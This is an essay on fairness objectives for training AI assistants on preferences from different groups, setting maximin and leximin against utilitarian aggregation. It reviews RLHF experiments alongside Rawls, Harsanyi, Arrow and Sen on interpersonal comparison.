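In the last column, minorities' win rates were 10 to 15 points higher with worst-group training than with pooled training on 10:1 data, and majorities did no worse. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their method on equal numbers of users from each group, so this comparison changes the mix of data as well as the objective. The column for equal groups is a fairer test. The minorities' gains there are 8, 2 and 3 points, and any win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the equal mix of data, which a developer could use without adopting maximin.

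Worst-group training also had a higher average win rate. With the two groups weighted equally, it beat pooled training on equal groups by 1.4 to 4.8 points across the three pairs. With the majority weighted ten to one, it beat pooled training on 10:1 data by 1.4 to 3.5 points. If pooled training had found the policy with the highest average win rate, no other policy could have beaten it on that average. Some of the difference may be noise, but the rest must come from the pooled reward, imperfect training, or a mismatch between reward and win rate. Whatever the cause, the experiment compared maximin with a poor implementation of the utilitarian rule.

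### Targeting the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO assigns a loss to each comparison, which is high when the policy leans towards the answer that the annotator rejected. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons, their objective is

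$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The method gives each group a weight. After each comparison, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and scales the policy update by that group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence, but the others keep some. The method also corrects for the size of each group's dataset, so that small groups are not disadvantaged merely because training samples them less often.

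A group can have the highest loss without getting the worst answers. Suppose members of one group agree with each other on 60 percent of comparisons and members of another on 95 percent. A policy that predicted both groups perfectly would still have an average loss of about 0.67 on the first and 0.20 on the second, so training would keep adding weight to the first group even after its loss could fall no further.

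Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can give each group a different answer. They prove that, with no limit on what the policy can represent, the policy that maximises the ordinary objective also solves the worst-group problem. Trade-offs between groups then arise only because the model's capacity and data are limited, so the experiments test how evenly a method learns several tasks.

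In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues' method reduced the worst group's loss by more than simple reweighting for group size did, especially when groups differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. The researchers then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one. The worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and the gaps between countries narrowed. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn.

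They also recognise that looking only at the worst case may be too cautious, and they propose a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

As $\chi$ rises from 0 to 1, the objective moves from an average weighted by $\mu_g$ to the worst case. The same formula can be applied to the hundred users' utilities, with the lowest utility in place of the highest loss. If the $\mu_g$ match the groups' sizes, P scores highest until $\chi$ reaches about 0.49. If the three groups have equal weight, Q overtakes P at about 0.14. The weights therefore matter as much as $\chi$, although a developer might easily treat them as a technical default. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to later work.

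### When the worst-off group is small

Maximin ignores group size in principle, but the results of maximin training depend on it because group size affects the training data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20 percent to bring the two groups close to parity.

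This happens because each group has its own reward model, whose estimated error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group alone. If a minority's share of a fixed dataset falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, it supplies a twentieth as many comparisons and the possible error grows about 4.5 times. The policy is then heavily optimised for a reward model that describes the group badly.

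Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and fit only the weights on those features separately for each group. They tested this on film reviews, where both simulated groups valued brevity to some degree, and on school mathematics problems, where both valued correct answers. The minority in the second test also wanted the reasoning explained through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score under maximin training with each kind of reward model:

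| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was tiny. On the mathematics problems, separate models did better when the minority was 15 percent or more, perhaps because a group with enough comparisons of its own gains little from a model built mostly around other people. Separate models also scored lower with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent minority, so something besides the amount of data affected the results.

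The researchers also trained maximin policies on the true rewards, which no real developer would have. Those policies gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above every figure in the table. Errors in the reward model can therefore remove a large part of the benefit that maximin would otherwise bring to the worst-off. Shared features recover some of that benefit, and so would collecting more comparisons from small groups.

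This might suggest that maximin needs more data than its rivals. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, part of the same project as the study of the Nash product described earlier, give reasons to doubt it. They prove a limit on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, and its form is the same for the average, the minimum and the Nash product:

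$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

$n$ is the number of comparisons from each party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features and $r$ the smaller number of underlying features the parties share. $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the answers the best policy would give, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the limit takes roughly four times as many comparisons under any of the three rules. If the parties supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of them, so a party with few comparisons weakens the guarantee for the average as well.

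Mukherjee and colleagues report an extra data requirement for maximin, which grows steeply when two groups are almost equally badly off. But their figure is an amount of data that suffices, and their proof requires training to identify the worst-off group correctly. Confusing two nearly equal groups does little harm, because the minimum hardly changes. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer has no strong statistical reason to prefer the sum.

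Pooled training gives more weight to parties who supply more data, and it fits a single reward to parties with different preferences. A simulation by Zhong and colleagues separates these two faults, which other experiments mix together. It had 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, and half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. One pooled reward model counted every comparison equally, and another gave every party equal weight. Equal weights were not enough, because no single reward could describe all three clusters, and both models fell well short of the best policy however much data they received. A policy trained with separate rewards to maximise the Nash product came closer than the first pooled model to the best attainable average, which is the utilitarian goal.

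### Training on the minimum without reaching it

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, come closer to comparing the rules directly. In their system, each group keeps its preference data private, scores the policy's answers itself and returns only the scores. The researchers compared three ways for the developer to combine the same scores: the average across groups, the score of the worst-performing group alone, and an adaptive rule of their own.

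The adaptive rule keeps a running record of each group's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives more weight to groups with poor records. With the settings used, a group with a record of 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.6. Every group keeps some weight, and the rule returns to a plain average when the scores are almost equal.

The researchers trained three small models on two surveys, one covering several countries and the other covering demographic groups in the United States. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each answer, or rank the answers by popularity. On the international survey, the adaptive rule gave both the highest average and the highest score for the worst group, on both tasks and for all three models. For example, Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.861, with a minimum of 0.843, when predicting the shares. Training on the minimum gave the worst group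 a lower score than this.

If training on the minimum had succeeded in maximising the worst group's score, no other rule could have left that group better off. The result is therefore evidence about the training process, not about maximin as a goal. Srewa and colleagues suggest that using one group's score at a time discards useful information from the others, and that learning can stall once the worst group improves. This is plausible when groups largely agree, because an answer that suits one tends to suit the rest. A developer committed to the worst-off might help them more by training on a smoother objective.

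There were exceptions on the American survey. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, training on the minimum scored slightly higher than the adaptive rule for the worst group (0.294 against 0.285) but lower on average (0.434 against 0.499). The philosophical dispute is about this kind of trade-off, between a small gain for the worst-off and a larger loss on average. When Qwen3-0.6B predicted the division of answers, training on the minimum even gave a higher average than the adaptive rule (0.823 against 0.780). In all these tests, the "groups" were predictions from another model fitted to survey data, so no person judged the trained policies.

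### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the two rules, a developer should train one policy on the average of the group rewards and another on their minimum, using the same comparisons and the same group reward models for both. The developer should report every group's score and whether the average counts groups or users equally. They should also check that the first policy has the higher average and the second has the higher minimum. If either check fails, at least one policy hasn't maximised its objective, and the experiment can't show how much is lost by choosing one rule over the other.

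Different rules may also produce similar results in practice. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues, who trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Choosing statements by the sum, the Nash product or a rule for the worst-off led to similar average ratings, and the most dissatisfied participants fared about equally well under each. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data used. But good compromises may commonly score well under every rule, in which case the choice of rule matters mainly on topics where no such compromise exists.

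None of these studies used full leximin as a training objective. Zhong and colleagues used the name in an early version of their paper, but the formula there contains only the lowest reward, and they call the same objective egalitarian in the revised version. Q and R tie under maximin, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model would favour whichever was closer to it.

A developer could train for leximin in stages. The first stage would raise the lowest group's score as far as possible, which takes C to 4. The second would hold C there while raising the next lowest group, which takes B to 6 and so selects Q. Because estimated scores are noisy and almost never tie exactly, the second stage must let C's score fall by a small amount, called a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the developer could use P 5 percent of the time, lowering each user in C from 4 to 3.9 and raising each user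 in A from 7 to 7.15. Someone would therefore have to choose how much a practical version of leximin allows of the trading between groups that the rule forbids, even if the amount is small.

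## Small gains for the worst-off against large losses for everyone else

A developer who follows leximin strictly can't lower the worst-off group's utility by even a hundredth of a point, however much everyone else would gain. Some of Rawls's first critics thought this was reason enough to reject maximin. Arrow pointed out that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost enough to reduce everyone else to poverty. As long as poverty is better than the patients' condition, maximin apparently requires a society to pay for the procedures.

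In one of Harsanyi's smaller examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought that the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient, as the less fortunate one, but that it was common sense to treat the other.

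This example is less damaging than it looks, because whichever patient goes untreated dies. If we count only the life each patient has left, the untreated patient gets nothing, so the lowest utility is the same whomever the doctor treats. Leximin then breaks the tie in favour of the patient who would recover fully. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if dying untreated would leave the cancer patient worse off than it would leave the other. That could be true if we judge whole lives and the cancer has already made part of that patient's life worse.

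Harsanyi's next example avoids the difficulty. Two people have all their material needs met, and society has resources left over that it can't divide between them. It could teach higher mathematics to one, who has exceptional talent and an all-consuming interest in the subject. Or it could give remedial training to the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie their shoelaces and get minor satisfaction from it. Harsanyi assumes that the disabled person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires society to choose the remedial training.

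These examples have one person on each side, so they test only whether the size of a gain or loss matters. Harsanyi then imagined a case with more people on one side. A treatment would very slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but society could afford it only by denying others a higher education. The difference principle would require the treatment no matter how many people had to go without an education or how much they wanted one.

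### From two people to a billion

Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, identified the step in leximin at which the number of people affected stops mattering. He found it appealing to give priority to the worse-off of two people, especially when we can tell who is worse off but not how much each would gain or lose. To get from two people to many, leximin relies on a condition he called *binary build-up*. Under this condition, if a change keeps everyone in the same order from worst-off to best-off, and is an improvement for each pair, considered alone, in a set of pairs that together include everyone, then it is an improvement for the whole community.

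The utilitarian rule violates this condition. Suppose a change takes three users from 2, 10 and 12 to 5, 8 and 10. The total rises from 12 to 13 for the first and second users alone, and from 14 to 15 for the first and third. For all three it falls from 24 to 23, because the first user gains 3 points while the other two lose 4 between them. Under leximin, the change is an improvement in all three comparisons, and would still be one if a billion users each lost 2 points. Sen asked whether giving one person's interests priority over everyone else's "really make[s] sense in a billion-person community".

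He also proved that the same is true of separability, the milder-sounding condition that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it. Anyone who accepts separability and always gives priority to the worse-off of two people must let the worst-off person overrule any number of others. To keep separability and avoid this result, we have to give up absolute priority even between two people, as prioritarians do.

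Sen thought the two-person example still counted against utilitarianism, even though leximin becomes less attractive as the community grows. The utilitarian rule has the opposite problem to leximin, since a gain of 0.01 points for each of a million users outweighs a loss of 10 points for each of 900 others.

Rawls has a partial reply to the complaint about one person's veto. *Who are the least advantaged?* notes that most writers apply the difference principle to the single worst-off person, whereas Rawls had a group in mind and called his principle a "limited aggregative" one. If the group is always the worst-off tenth of users, there are at most nine people outside it for each person inside. But the result can depend on the fraction chosen. In the example of the hundred users, Q gives the worst-off group a higher average than P if the group has 36 members or fewer, and P gives it a higher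 average if the group is larger. The sizes of gains and losses outside the group still don't count.

### Whether such choices arise

Rawls raised this objection himself. He wrote that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compared this with a choice between two gambles, one paying either 0 or $n$ and the other either $1/n$ or 1. Maximin always favours the second because its worst outcome is better. If $n$ is 1,000, the first gamble pays either nothing or \$1,000, and the second pays either a tenth of a cent or \$1. Rawls agreed that choosing the second gamble is irrational once $n$ is large enough.

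Rawls replied that real societies don't face such choices. In the first edition of his book, in a passage Arrow quotes, he claimed that raising the prospects of the more advantaged continuously improves the situation of the worst-off. Higher rewards presumably pay for training and encourage better work, which benefits everyone. Arrow called this assumption *close-knittedness*.

The assumption seemed clearly false to Arrow as a claim about actual societies, because a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. If taxes are so high that able people work much less and revenue falls, lowering them helps both the taxpayers and the people who live on the revenue. At lower rates, the two groups' interests conflict.

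Arrow's other answer was that the assumption, if true, would make Rawls's principle unnecessary, because maximin and the sum of utilities recommend the same policies when everyone's satisfaction rises together. He thought maximin would have unacceptable consequences only in a world where the two rules differed. Harsanyi accepted this but believed the rules do differ in our world.

The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* defines close-knitness more carefully. Changing one group's prospects always changes everyone else's, but one group can still lose when another gains. Rawls adds that the difference principle doesn't depend on this condition. When the interests of the better-off and the least favoured conflict, he says, the better-off shouldn't have a veto over benefits for the least favoured. This avoids Arrow's dilemma but brings back the original objection, because it admits that the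 two rules can conflict.

Rawls also replaced the sentence Arrow had quoted. In the new one, the better-off get more only where this is needed to help those at the bottom. That describes what the difference principle permits, and is no reason to think that a society will never have to give up a billion dollars to save the worst-off a penny.

This reply is in some tension with Rawls's criticism of utilitarians. When critics say the utilitarian rule could justify slavery, utilitarians often answer that in any real society the calculation would come out against it. Rawls thought such predictions might be only probably true, and preferred to build the protection of liberty into the principles themselves. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a penny shouldn't outweigh a billion dollars should want a principle with that limit built in.

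### Institutions and individual cases

In 1974 Rawls gave a different reply, that maximin wasn't meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, because it was "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered in a postscript that this was a "singularly inept defense", since his examples had nothing to do with scale. A government also has to decide whether medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and its decision may affect several hundred thousand people. It faces a similar choice between highly gifted students and students with severe disabilities. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls really believed that basic moral principles change once the number of people affected passes some threshold.

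In a note to *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), Rawls denied that the number of people involved is enough to decide which principles apply. He wrote that he had proposed maximin as one of several principles for a society's main institutions, never as a basis for all morality. He conceded that he couldn't reply adequately in the note to Harsanyi's "forceful objections".

Rawls is right that a constitution can differ from a hospital ward in more than size. A constitution assigns people's rights and shapes their life prospects, while a doctor works within rules that others have made. But this doesn't answer Harsanyi's larger examples, because national spending on health and education also shapes people's prospects.

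In the same essay, Rawls also assumes that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and leaves special health care and severe mental disability for later. This restriction does exclude Harsanyi's examples and probably Arrow's medical procedure. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, finds it unclear how a rule that maximises the happiness of the worst-off person relates to Rawls's considered view. Sen's objection still applies under the restriction, because it requires only that one person be slightly worse off than everyone else. And a developer who adopted the restriction would exclude some of the people a worst-group objective is supposed to help, such as users with disabilities.

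Rawls also warned against relying too much on counterexamples. He thought that every theory is presumably mistaken somewhere, and that what matters is which one is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi accepted this for matters of detail but not for a theory's most basic principle. He agreed that the two theories give similar advice in most everyday situations, so he thought we should judge them by those where they differ.

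He did see a use for maximin as an approximation, since it works with rougher comparisons between people. If a study using maximin finds that the best top rate of income tax is 50 percent, a utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no higher than that, and probably a little lower. A developer could use a worst-group objective in the same way, to find the most a reasonable policy might give up for the worst-off group.

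### Exchange rates in training

Suppose the developer in the example of the hundred users can also train a policy T, which gives each user in A 4.01, each user in B 6 and each user in C 4.01. Compared with Q, T gives each of the ten users in C 0.01 points more and each of the seventy in A 2.99 points less. The total gain is 0.1 and the total loss is 209.3, yet maximin and leximin both favour T. Softer weightings favour Q. In Arrow's family of rules, which runs from the average to maximin as the exponent $a$ rises, T ranks above Q only when $a$ exceeds about 830.

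Real training could produce trades like this. Suppose that groups A and C disagree only about the length of an answer. A's ideal is 300 words and C's is 100, and utility falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. If $x$ is the length in hundreds of words, then

$$u_A = 10-(x-3)^2, \qquad u_C = 4-(x-1)^2$$

C is worse off than A at every length between the two ideals, so maximin selects 100 words. The last column of the table shows how much each user in A gains, relative to 100 words, for every point each user in C loses.

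| Length in words | Each user in A | Each user in C | A's gain per point lost by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 4.00 | |
| 101 | 6.04 | 3.9999 | 399 |
| 110 | 6.39 | 3.99 | 39 |
| 150 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 275 | 9.94 | 0.94 | 1.3 |

Lengthening the answer from 100 to 110 words hardly bothers users in C, who wanted 100, but is a noticeable improvement for users in A, who wanted 300. A has seventy users and C has ten, so the total gain is 273 times the total loss. But the utilitarian rule selects 275 words, which leaves C with less than 1 point. A developer can reasonably reject both 100 and 275 words.

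These extreme rates depend on C remaining worst off even under the policy it likes best. If A's formula also started from 4, both groups would have 3 points at 200 words, and maximin would select that length. At 210 words, each user in C would have 0.21 points less and each user in A 0.19 more. So the losses to other users under maximin depend on whether the worst-off group can catch up with them. A developer can investigate this before choosing the objective.

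The penalty for drifting from the reference model partly limits such trades. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the first giving each group the same utility as policy Q and the second the same utility as T. The reference model gives each answer half the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward scores match the utilities. C is the lowest group, so the worst-group objective depends only on C's scores and the penalty. The second answer is better for C by 0.01, which raises its probability from 50 to 52.5 percent. On average, each user in A loses about 0.07 points instead of 2.99, while each user in C gains only 0.00025.

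The penalty has therefore reduced the size of the trade but not its rate. Each user in A still loses 299 points for each point gained by a user in C. The penalty doesn't depend on A's loss, so it would limit a harmless improvement for C just as strongly. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the policy would give the second answer almost every time.

Measurement error can make this problem worse. Suppose the difference between C's scores under two policies varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. To estimate an average difference of 0.01 with a standard error half that size, the developer needs about 40,000 prompts. With fewer, the developer may take 3 points from each user in A because of an apparent benefit to C that doesn't exist. A small tolerance helps. If the developer lets C's utility fall up to 0.1 below its maximum, Q becomes acceptable again and each user in A recovers nearly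 all of the 3 points.

We can learn little from published tests about how often training involves such steep trades. In the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, worst-group training helped the minorities without clearly hurting the majorities. Those groups resemble the close-knit society that Arrow described, and his answer applies to them too. If everyone can gain together, a policy that really maximised the sum would make the same improvements. These results are therefore no evidence that majorities would lose little from worst-group training when people want incompatible things.

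The closest thing to a measurement of the tradeoff between the worst-off group and everyone else comes from Srewa and colleagues' American survey. In the one test where training on the minimum did best for the worst group, that group gained 0.009 and the average fell by 0.065, about seven times as much. A gain that small may well be noise. To measure the tradeoff properly, researchers could choose prompts on which the groups want incompatible answers, train a series of policies with increasing weight on the worst-off group, and report how much the others lose for each point that group gains.

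### Whether an assistant is part of the basic structure

A developer might still appeal to the difference principle if an assistant's policy is like the institutions Rawls had in mind. Rawls applied his principles only to the basic structure of society, and his examples of what belongs to it are the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the family. Hodgson (2020), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, calls this limit the "basic structure restriction" and notes that including the family is more contentious than the other examples. An assistant isn't on the list, and Rawls's answer to Harsanyi implies that having many millions of users isn't enough to make it part of the basic structure.

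Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we should think of the basic structure of society as made up of sociotechnical systems, in which people, rules and machines work together, and that AI increasingly shapes how these systems operate. Gabriel concludes that egalitarian principles of justice apply to AI used in these contexts, so it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes.

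The argument that an assistant is part of the basic structure depends on how people use the assistant. It is plausible when a benefits office uses the assistant to explain who can claim support, because a poor answer may cost someone income they are entitled to. It is much less plausible when someone asks the same assistant to choose between a gold and a silver necklace. A developer who trains one policy for both uses can't treat the whole policy as part of the basic structure just because some of its answers are.

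Even where Gabriel's argument applies, it doesn't lead directly to a worst-group objective. Rawls expected equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy to prevent extreme trades between the better-off and the worst-off. A worst-group objective adopts the difference principle without them, and nothing in it prevents the developer from choosing T.

The people an assistant serves worst may also not be the worst-off people in society. Rawls applies the difference principle to people's overall prospects. Suppose lawyers get 9 points from the rest of society and 1 from an assistant that oversimplifies legal questions, while casual workers get 2 from the rest of society and 3 from the assistant. A worst-group objective might raise the lawyers' score from the assistant to 2 and lower the workers' to 2. If the points add up, the lawyers go from 10 to 11 and the workers from 5 to 4.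 The lowest score from the assistant has risen, but the workers, who were already worse off overall, have lost. A developer who wants to follow Rawls would therefore need to know how users are faring in the rest of their lives, which their choices between answers don't show.

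## Comparing satisfaction between users

A developer can't tell from choices between answers which users the assistant itself serves worst. The example of the hundred users assumed that a 2 for someone in group C means less satisfaction than a 10 for someone in group A. A real developer needs evidence for such comparisons, and leximin and the utilitarian rule require different kinds of evidence.

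### Levels and units

A *level comparison* is a judgment about who is better off. For example, a user in C under policy P is worse off than a user in A under policy Q. A *unit comparison* is a judgment about whose gain or loss is larger. For example, when the policy changes from P to Q, each user in A loses 3 points and each user in C gains only 2.

Leximin uses only users' levels of satisfaction, ordering people from worst off to best off and ignoring the size of the gaps between them. The utilitarian sum needs only a common unit for measuring gains and losses. A utilitarian choosing between P and Q asks whether seventy losses of 3 outweigh ten gains of 2, and the answer is the same whether C's users start at 2 or at 200.

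Arrow thought this gave maximin an advantage. He argued that people's choices are our only evidence about their utilities, and that choices between definite outcomes show the order of their preferences but not the strength. If so, it makes no sense to say that one person's gain is twice another's, and a sum of utilities has no meaning. Maximin only requires us to rank people by how well off they are, so Arrow called Rawls's system "epistemologically less demanding" in this respect. He didn't think this solved the problem, because someone still has to explain what it means for one person to be worse off than another.

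One proposal, extended sympathy, is to ask an observer whose position they would rather be in, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, points out that the answer expresses only that observer's point of view. Two observers may disagree about whether it is worse to be a novice who gets a baffling answer or an expert who gets a shallow one. He also cites Elisha Pazner's proof that combining several observers' rankings, under conditions like those of Arrow's impossibility theorem, makes one observer a dictator.

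### Which rules each kind of comparison allows

Sen turned assumptions about what we know into conditions on the rule. If two sets of utility numbers carry the same information, the rule must rank the policies the same way under both. If we can't compare levels of utility between people, adding 100 to all of one person's utilities changes nothing we know, so a rule that changes its choice must be relying on information we don't have.

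The table shows the main results that d’Aspremont surveys, several of which grew out of his work with Gevers. All the results assume that the rule can rank any possible lists of utilities and uses no other information.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | Other conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate increasing function for each person | An option better for everyone is better; no dictator | None (Arrow's theorem) |
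| Units | A separate constant for each person and one common multiplier | Pareto principle, anonymity | The sum |
| Levels | One increasing function applied to everyone | Pareto principle, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
| Levels and units | One constant and one multiplier, the same for everyone | The same four, and at least three people | Leximin, or a rule that follows the sum except possibly when totals tie |

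Arrow's theorem holds even if we know the relative size of each person's own gains, for instance from their choices between gambles, as long as we can't compare those gains between people. So before we can add up the utilities that Harsanyi defended as a measure of welfare, we need some way to compare them between people.

The result for the sum has a short proof. For two users, anonymity makes the utilities $(t, 0)$ and $(0, t)$ equally good. If levels carry no information, we can subtract $t$ from the second user's utility in both cases, so $(t, -t)$ and $(0, 0)$ are also equally good. Transferring any amount of utility between the users therefore makes no difference. Only the total matters, and by the Pareto principle a larger total is better.

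To derive leximin, suppose one policy gives two users satisfaction levels of 2 and 10, and another gives them 4 and 7. If only levels matter, we can stretch the scale as long as we keep the four numbers in order, so the same choice could be between (2, 1,000) and (2.01, 7). With anonymity and separability, every conflict of this kind must have the same outcome: either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. *Minimal equity* requires that the better-off person not always win, so the worse-off person must. Without separability, other rules are possible, including one that mainly follows the median user.

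The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity. This leads d'Aspremont to the "disturbing conclusion" that assumptions about information can entirely explain the difference between the sum and leximin. Someone who accepts all the other conditions would have to choose between the two rules based on which comparisons are possible, without considering what people owe one another.

In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved the result in the table's last row. Even when we can compare both levels and units, the four conditions rule out almost every objective between the total and the minimum. If we also require that small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking, only the total remains. Of the compromises described earlier, a weighted mixture of the average and the minimum, like the one Ramesh and colleagues propose, avoids this result by violating separability. The Nash product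 keeps separability but requires a true zero, which is more information than the last row allows.

The assumption that only utility matters is also open to dispute. Sen imagined a rich, cheerful motorcyclist and a poor, miserable pedestrian, with utilities of 10 and 4. A tax that helps the pedestrian changes these to 8 and 7, and so does an accident in which the motorcyclist falls into a ditch and the pedestrian enjoys the sight. Under a rule based only on utilities, the tax and the accident are equally good. For the same reason, under all the rules in the table, a user's pleasure in an answer that mocks another group would count the same as any other satisfaction.

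### What choices between answers leave open

Developers usually have comparisons between answers, which in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on differences in reward. If we add a constant $c$ to every reward of group $g$, it cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r_g(x,y)+c)-(r_g(x,y')+c)\big)=\sigma\big(r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,y')\big)$$

The group's choice probabilities stay the same, so no amount of comparison data can reveal the constant. It could even differ for every prompt.

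The constant has no effect on the utilitarian choice, because it raises the total by the same amount under every policy. But it can change which group is worst off. Suppose we add 5 to all of group C's utilities in the example of the hundred users:

| Policy | Each user in A (70) | Each user in B (20) | Each user in C (10) | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 7 | 890 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 9 | 700 | 6 |
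| R | 5 | 5 | 9 | 540 | 5 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 8 | 350 | 3 |

P still has the highest total and still leads Q by 190, but the leximin choice changes from Q to P. Under both policies the twenty lowest utilities are 6 and the next ten are 7, but the thirty-first is 10 under P and 7 under Q. Maximin ranked Q above P before, but now ranks them equally. If we add 6 to the utilities of both B and C instead, A becomes the worst-off group under Q, and P becomes the only maximin choice. Every user would make the same choices between answers in all these cases.

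The advantage Arrow saw in maximin therefore belongs to the sum instead. If everyone's choices are equally noisy, the developer can learn about units but not levels from comparisons between answers (the second row of the table of results). Among the rules that satisfy anonymity and the Pareto principle, only the sum then never depends on the unknown constants. Arrow had in mind choices that reveal only an order, whereas a Bradley–Terry model gets its units from how often people choose one answer over another.

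Worst-group training still produces a definite policy because the software fixes the constants, perhaps through the reward model's random initialisation or a loss term that pulls scores towards zero. A developer who centres each group's rewards on the answers in the dataset is assuming that those answers satisfy every group equally on average. If the answers all came from a model that neglects C, centring would remove any sign of the neglect, and the worst-group objective might protect another group instead.

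Some reward models have no explicit constant. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights $\theta_g$ for group $g$. But the zero point of the features is arbitrary. Adding the same list of numbers $v$ to the features of every answer changes group $g$'s rewards by $\theta_g \cdot v$, a different constant for each group, without changing any predicted choices. These constants might also help explain why maximin training with separate reward models did worse for a 5 percent minority than for a 1 percent minority in Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

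### Can entropy identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that seems to avoid the problem. For each group they define the distribution over answers

$$\nu_g(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_g(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_g(x)}$$

where $Z_g(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the policy that ordinary training would produce for that group alone. Its entropy is high when it spreads probability over many answers and low when it concentrates on a few. According to the lemma, when a policy solves the penalised maximin problem, the group with the lowest average reward is the one whose distribution has the highest entropy.

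The lemma can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves $\nu_g$ and its entropy unchanged. In one counterexample, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and $\beta=1$. The first group's rewards for the answers are 3 and 0, so its distribution puts 95 percent probability on its favourite. The second group's rewards are 11 and 10, so its distribution puts only 73 percent on its favourite and has higher entropy. Yet the second group gets a reward of at least 10 from any policy, while the first never gets more than 3.

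To see where the proof goes wrong, we can rewrite a group's penalised score for a single prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\left(\ln Z_g-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_g)\right)$$

The proof drops the term $\ln Z_g$, which would include any constant added to the rewards. It then averages $-\ln \nu_g$ over answers drawn from $\nu_g$, when it should use answers drawn from the trained policy. Both steps are harmless if $Z_g$ is the same for every group and the trained policy matches every group's own distribution. But in that case the groups don't conflict, because they all want the same policy.

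High entropy is better evidence that a group has weak or inconsistent preferences than that it is the worst off. A developer who used the lemma to find the worst-off group might instead help the people who care least which answer they get. The lemma also affects the researchers' estimate of how much extra data maximin needs, because they use the difference between two groups' entropies to measure how close the groups are to tying for worst off.

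### Why consistent choosers get more weight

The sum avoids the problem of constants but still requires a common unit. Suppose a user's preference for one answer is worth $d$ points and $\tau$ measures the randomness in that user's choices. The user chooses the preferred answer with probability $\sigma(d/\tau)$, so the fitted reward gap is $d/\tau$. If two users each have 2 points at stake, but one has $\tau = 1$ and the other $\tau = 2$, the steadier user picks the preferred answer 88 percent of the time and the other 73 percent. Their fitted gaps are 2 and 1, so a developer who adds up the fitted rewards gives the steadier user twice the weight.

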